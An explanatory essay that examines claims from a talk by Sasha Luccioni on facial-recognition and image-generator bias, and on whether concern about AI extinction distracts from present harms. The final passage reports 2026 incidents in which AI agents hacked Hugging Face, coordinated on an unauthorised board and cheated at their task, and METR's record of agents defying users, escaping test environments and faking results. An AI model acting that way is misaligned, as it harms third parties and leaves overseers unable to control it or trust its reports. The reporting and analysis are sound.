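This is the best evidence for Luccioni's belief that measurement leads to action. All three companies' programs improved most for the group they had served worst. Amazon, which the first study had not covered, still had an error rate of 31% for darker-skinned women in the second study. Public embarrassment probably caused much of the improvement, since the researchers had named the companies.

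The programs tested in *Gender Shades* guessed a person's sex, while police use facial recognition to identify people. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested algorithms for this task. Many falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, although some of the most accurate showed little difference.

In December 2025 the British government published tests showing bias in a system that police used to search their image database. At one setting, searches produced false matches for 0.04% of white people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people, and for almost 10% of Black women. The government said it had bought a new algorithm without significant bias. Since better algorithms exist, a police force that keeps using a biased one does so by choice, and published error rates can reveal this.

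Porcha Woodruff's case shows how a false match can lead to an arrest. In early 2023, Detroit police investigating a carjacking ran an image from a petrol station's video through facial recognition, which returned an old police photograph of Woodruff. The victim then picked her out of a set of photographs, and officers arrested her at home and held her for about 11 hours. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. She sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2025, ruling that the victim's identification had given the police enough reason to arrest her.

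That identification was weaker evidence than it seemed. Facial recognition looks for people who resemble the suspect, so a witness who sees the result may well pick the same wrong person. More accurate software would make such mistakes rarer, but police also need rules for when it fails. Detroit adopted some in 2024, when it settled with Robert Williams, a Black man whom its police had arrested after a false match. Its officers may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition result, or because of a photo line-up that directly follows one.

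### Checking "almost 100 percent"

The Stable Bias Explorer came out of *Stable Bias*, a study of image generators by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023). They asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion for portraits of people in 150 professions. They took the professions from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to compare the pictures with the real workforce. Most prompts also contained an adjective, such as "ambitious" or "gentle". Each generator made 210 images per profession.

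The people in these images do not exist, so they have no gender or ethnicity to look up, and the researchers did not want to assign labels by appearance. They had a captioning model describe each image and counted how often the captions included "man" or "woman". They also made 2,040 images from prompts that named a gender or ethnicity, such as "Latinx man", and used software to sort them into groups that looked alike. Then they checked which group each picture of a worker most resembled. If the pictures of lawyers cluster around images from prompts for white men, the generator depicts a narrow range of people as lawyers.

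Luccioni said in the talk that the models show lawyers and CEOs as men "almost 100 percent of the time". The captions give these shares of men:

| | CEOs | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 90.1% | 87.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95.7% | 89.3% |

She was right about DALL-E 2 and exaggerated a little about Stable Diffusion, which depicted about one lawyer in eight or nine as a woman. The labour statistics also support her, since men held only 71% of CEO jobs. Her statement that whiteness and masculinity dominated "across all 150 professions" is true on average but not of every job. For childcare workers, at least 98% of the captions for each generator's images mentioned a woman.

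The gap was largest in mixed professions. In the version published later that year, Luccioni and colleagues ranked 146 professions by their share of women and divided them into fifths. In the middle fifth, women held 47% of the real jobs, but only 32% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images and 6% of DALL-E 2's resembled the groups associated with women. The captioning model has its own biases, and the researchers could not tell whether OpenAI altered their prompts, but neither problem is likely to explain such a large gap.

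The talk's most alarming example of this bias has weaker support. Luccioni warns of police using image generators to draw suspects. When she and her co-authors wrote the preprint, they knew of prototype code for such software but had found no evidence of its use in a product. The example was still a future risk at that point, though the talk asks people to focus on present harms instead.

Luccioni presented the explorer at a UN event on gender bias, but she said no legislator had used it, and she names no company that chose or changed a model because of it. Companies could use it this way, because diversity varied among the 11 more models her team tested, all adapted from Stable Diffusion, depending on how developers had adapted them.

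### Newer image generators

The bias persists in some newer systems. For *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026) asked Midjourney for portraits in 67 occupations without specifying a gender. Midjourney showed a man in 82% of the images when the prompt named the occupation, and in 66% when the prompt described the role instead (for example, someone who helps people in hospital). Women make up 47% of employed Americans. The researchers made only one image per occupation for each kind of prompt, so the results are unreliable for any single job, but the overall bias toward men is clear.

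Other models do better on gender. *BiasIG* (2026) compares eight, most of them later than those in Luccioni's study, and finds that all but the oldest are fairly balanced between the sexes but do much worse on racial diversity. Models can also overrepresent women. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), most models roughly matched the American workforce in dental jobs, but two versions of Stable Diffusion 3 showed considerably more women.

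Google's Gemini is the best-known case of overcorrection. In February 2024 it produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers, and Google stopped it from generating images of people for several months. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range was plainly wrong.

Developers therefore have to decide what a fair picture would be. Luccioni compares the images with labour statistics in the talk, but the preprint uses a stricter standard, under which the mix of people should be the same for every profession. By that standard, a generator that matched the real workforce would still be biased, because it would show mostly women as nurses and mostly men as roofers. Legislators can use the explorer to see how far a model is from either standard, but they would still have to choose which one to write into law.

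## Does concern about extinction distract from present harms?

Luccioni fears that talk of extinction uses up the time legislators need to write rules such as a fairness standard for image generators. The distraction argument could mean that people who hear about extinction worry less about bias or emissions. It could also mean that legislators, funders and journalists neglect present harms, or that AI companies encourage fears about the future to escape regulation now. These claims need separate evidence, because voters could stay just as worried about bias while their government spends its time on something else.

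### What people worry about

Extinction is more gripping than a false match in a police database, so it is reasonable to suspect that people who hear about extinction lose interest in present harms. Luccioni made this criticism of the 2023 pause letter. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues add in their 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that people take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to settle on one topic.

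Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether concern about extinction has this effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

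Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have. The extinction headlines did make people take existential risk more seriously. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The same headlines changed the ratings of immediate risks as follows:

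| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the drop of 0.42 fits the distraction argument. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The rise of 0.18 was the only change in the table that was statistically significant after this correction.

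The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, which may differ from what they think after months of news. The ratings also didn't force anyone to choose between risks. Participants could give every risk a ten, whereas people following the news have limited time to read about them. And because the control group read nothing, the comparison doesn't test whether newspapers drop stories about bias to make room for stories about extinction, which is another way distraction could work. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes a more careful claim than her paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present problems.

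Extinction may not concern people as much as critics assume. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. Web searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the open letters. The researchers work for advocacy and communications groups and want strong rules against catastrophic risks. Like Luccioni, they recommend emphasising everyday harms, but for nearly the opposite reason, since they think this is the best way to get those rules.

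Arvind Narayanan, who had complained of distraction in 2023, said in response to the Zurich study that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished individual opinion from campaigning groups' influence on policy, but thought that the feared distraction had not happened in policy either, because campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work.

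### Laws, money and research

Concern about extinction is more likely to distract institutions than individuals, because institutions have limited time and money. Richards and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics cannot study every risk, and funders have to choose. Anyone who wants preventing extinction to be a "global priority" is asking for a share of that time and money. Joy Buolamwini made the same objection in October 2023, saying that people who rank hypothetical harms above existing ones shift money and legislative attention away from the existing ones.

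Richards and colleagues also describe a direct conflict between the two goals. A government that fears uncontrollable AI may restrict the open release of models and datasets, which could make AI less transparent and help monopolies. Such restrictions should especially worry Luccioni, because her energy measurements depend on open models.

But an argument from limited attention can also count against Luccioni's own priorities. The same essay calls AI's emissions "minuscule" compared with those of computing as a whole. A legislator who followed its reasoning might drop emissions, Luccioni's first topic, along with extinction. Limited attention is a reason to rank every risk, near or distant, by its size and likelihood.

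Much of the evidence on institutions comes from a late-2023 data analysis, which covers policy, web searches, social media followers and grants, and includes a comparison with environmentalism. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies heavily on it. The analysis's author works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction.

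The author noted that President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued months after the extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini called the order "quite comprehensive". Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, so a change of president did more to end those measures than talk of extinction did. Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that national governments and existing international processes were better placed to deal with present harms.

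The author built a simple statistical model of Google searches from January 2022 onwards that accounted for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), searches for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3, the clearest sign of distraction, and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Copyright covers far more than AI, and searches for both "copyright" and "AI ethics" were higher after extinction became news than before. The author says the model surely leaves out other causes and calls the result weak evidence.

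Critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers faster once extinction was in the news, and they did not lose funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. That November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But grants take months to decide, so a shift in funders' priorities might not have shown up yet. The comparison with environmentalism was also largely inconclusive. Few people complain that concern about climate change distracts from air pollution, but the author thought that perhaps they should, since air pollution contributes to about a tenth of all deaths.

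Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, see a "visibility gap" in the British summit and the G7's talks on AI, which they say put speculative catastrophes ahead of documented harms. They reviewed 167 papers on the harms of large general-purpose models and sorted these harms into 14 categories, so policymakers had plenty of research on present harms to draw on. But the team did not count topics in laws, budgets or policy documents, so the claim that policymakers neglected this research rests on the team's reading of events. Many of the papers were about bias, which suggests that academics, at least, had not lost interest in it.

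Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. By early December, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI (the most advanced models), as the publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, but none has become law. A critic could fairly say that federal legislators are now concentrating on the most dramatic dangers, though none of the proposals would override stronger state laws.

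Voters were acting on harms much closer to Luccioni's. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states that November, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Fear of AI catastrophe had been prominent in the news since the summer, and it evidently did not stop voters from acting on these concerns. It could still have reduced the time Congress spent on present harms, but nobody has measured whether it did. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the risks of treating AI as human, still lists funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

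### What companies gain

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* accused AI companies of benefiting from talk of doomsday. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation, and that the debate lets a small group of executives dominate decisions about the rules. There is good reason to be suspicious, because a company that warns about a machine nobody has built yet can look responsible without changing anything it sells today. It can also support rules that would apply only to future systems and so cost it nothing for now.

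Swoboda and colleagues turn this into a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives who want self-regulation dominate policy discussions, helps companies direct debate toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the researchers ask whether each effect happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

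They accept that funding for generative AI soared to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the concern about extinction. Executives are prominent in debates about many other industries too, but there they usually play risks down, as tobacco companies did. The researchers find little evidence that companies direct discussion toward the future, and cite Google's public apology for Gemini's historically inaccurate pictures as a sign that present failures worry companies too. On politicians, they point to California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

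The comparison with tobacco is their best point. But an apology after a public scandal is little evidence of what a company's lobbyists tell legislators, and the Californian example looks dated now that Congress has three proposals on frontier models. In reply to the second premise, they argue that attention to one risk can increase attention to others, but they rely on the 2023 data analysis for this, so the two works are not independent evidence. They also accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning a dataset, which might do nothing to prevent extinction.

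In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies warned of grave danger and called for slower development, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). This is an odd way to avoid regulation, although companies give up little by calling for restraint until a law enforces it. In UW News' *Q&A* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wondered whether OpenAI wanted to show that its systems were as scary as Anthropic's. His colleague Chirag Shah partly agreed that companies are creating a scare to distract the public, but thought the security threats were also real. Both can be true, since a company can profit from a real danger. The companies' motives are a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't work for them.

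### Shared causes and shared remedies

Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, reject the choice between addressing present harms and preventing extinction. Both are AI researchers who helped draft the May 2023 extinction statement and collect signatures for it. They point out that most signatories were academics outside the industry. The disagreement divides colleagues at Mila, where Chan was a doctoral student, Luccioni had worked, and three of the four people who wrote the essay on limited attention are members.

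They argue that the two kinds of harm have common causes. One is that developers cannot reliably make AI systems behave as intended. For example, an American health system used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm measured need by past spending, so it discriminated against Black patients, on whom the health system had spent less. A far more capable AI with a badly chosen goal could do far more damage. The other cause is competition without much accountability, which pushes companies and governments to use AI before checking it. The Dutch tax authority, for example, used unchecked risk profiles to accuse families of fraud, and drove tens of thousands of them into poverty.

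This account fits bias well, but only the part about weak accountability fits the talk's other examples. Developers intended to train models on artists' work, and a data centre causes emissions even when it runs as planned. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) links the two concerns differently, by suggesting how AI systems already in use, or soon to be, could add to existential risks from other sources.

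Brauner and Chan propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social effects. Luccioni has also asked for outside audits and openness about training data. An auditor with access to a model could check both whether it discriminates and whether it tries to evade control. Her preference for small models might help too, since a company that stopped building ever larger ones would use less energy and take fewer steps toward superintelligence.

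Her measuring tools, however, such as an emissions meter and a search tool for artists, do nothing about loss of control. Likewise, testing whether a model can escape from a secure computer does not help people who live beside a gas-powered data centre. Brauner and Chan accept that the two problems sometimes need different work. In those cases, money spent on one is not available for the other, and the two sides may want opposite rules for open models.

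### What follows from not knowing the future

Luccioni says nobody knows what AI will do in 10 or 20 years. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) replies to *Nature*'s editorial with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who warned that cold could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. By Price's rule, Luccioni could set extinction aside only if she knew it was extremely unlikely.

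Climate policy also requires acting under uncertainty. Luccioni rightly wants companies to cut emissions now, even though scientists cannot say exactly how much the world will warm by 2100. Her defenders can answer that climate forecasts are based on mechanisms that scientists have measured, such as how much heat carbon dioxide traps. Nobody has comparable measurements of how AI might wipe out humanity, so estimates of that risk are based on people's judgments. In one survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance to outcomes such as extinction if AI reaches human-level intelligence.

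In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the probability of catastrophic harm from 24 AI risks over five years, and let them revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. The experts gave "dangerous capabilities", such as deception and skill at designing weapons, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody takes new precautions. Even with precautions, they put the chance above 10% for five risks, including environmental harm. "Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies.

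The defenders are right that these numbers are much weaker than a climate forecast. Price replies that the difference is one of degree, because *Challenger*'s engineers had no large statistical trials either and people often have to act on rough expert judgement. His rule justifies taking the risk seriously, but it is no guide to how much to spend on it or whether that money should come from work on bias.

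Richards and colleagues give a better reason for waiting than a lack of knowledge. They think an AI would need people until machines ran the whole economy, from mines to chip factories, so humanity would see the danger coming and have many chances to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, because a superintelligent system might manipulate people into giving it what it needed.

"Hypothetical" no longer describes loss of control well after the events of 2026, though those events are not evidence of extinction. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, Luccioni's former employer, and coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The attack was a present harm, and it fits Luccioni's demand for action on damage that people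 can see. Some experts read it as an ordinary security failure. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated at the task it was given.

Even so, the attack suggests that people may not notice trouble in time. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that investigators found roughly 700 agents had taken part over six days, while earlier accounts mentioned only one or two. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and examine their training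 data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Luccioni was asking for much the same access in 2023.
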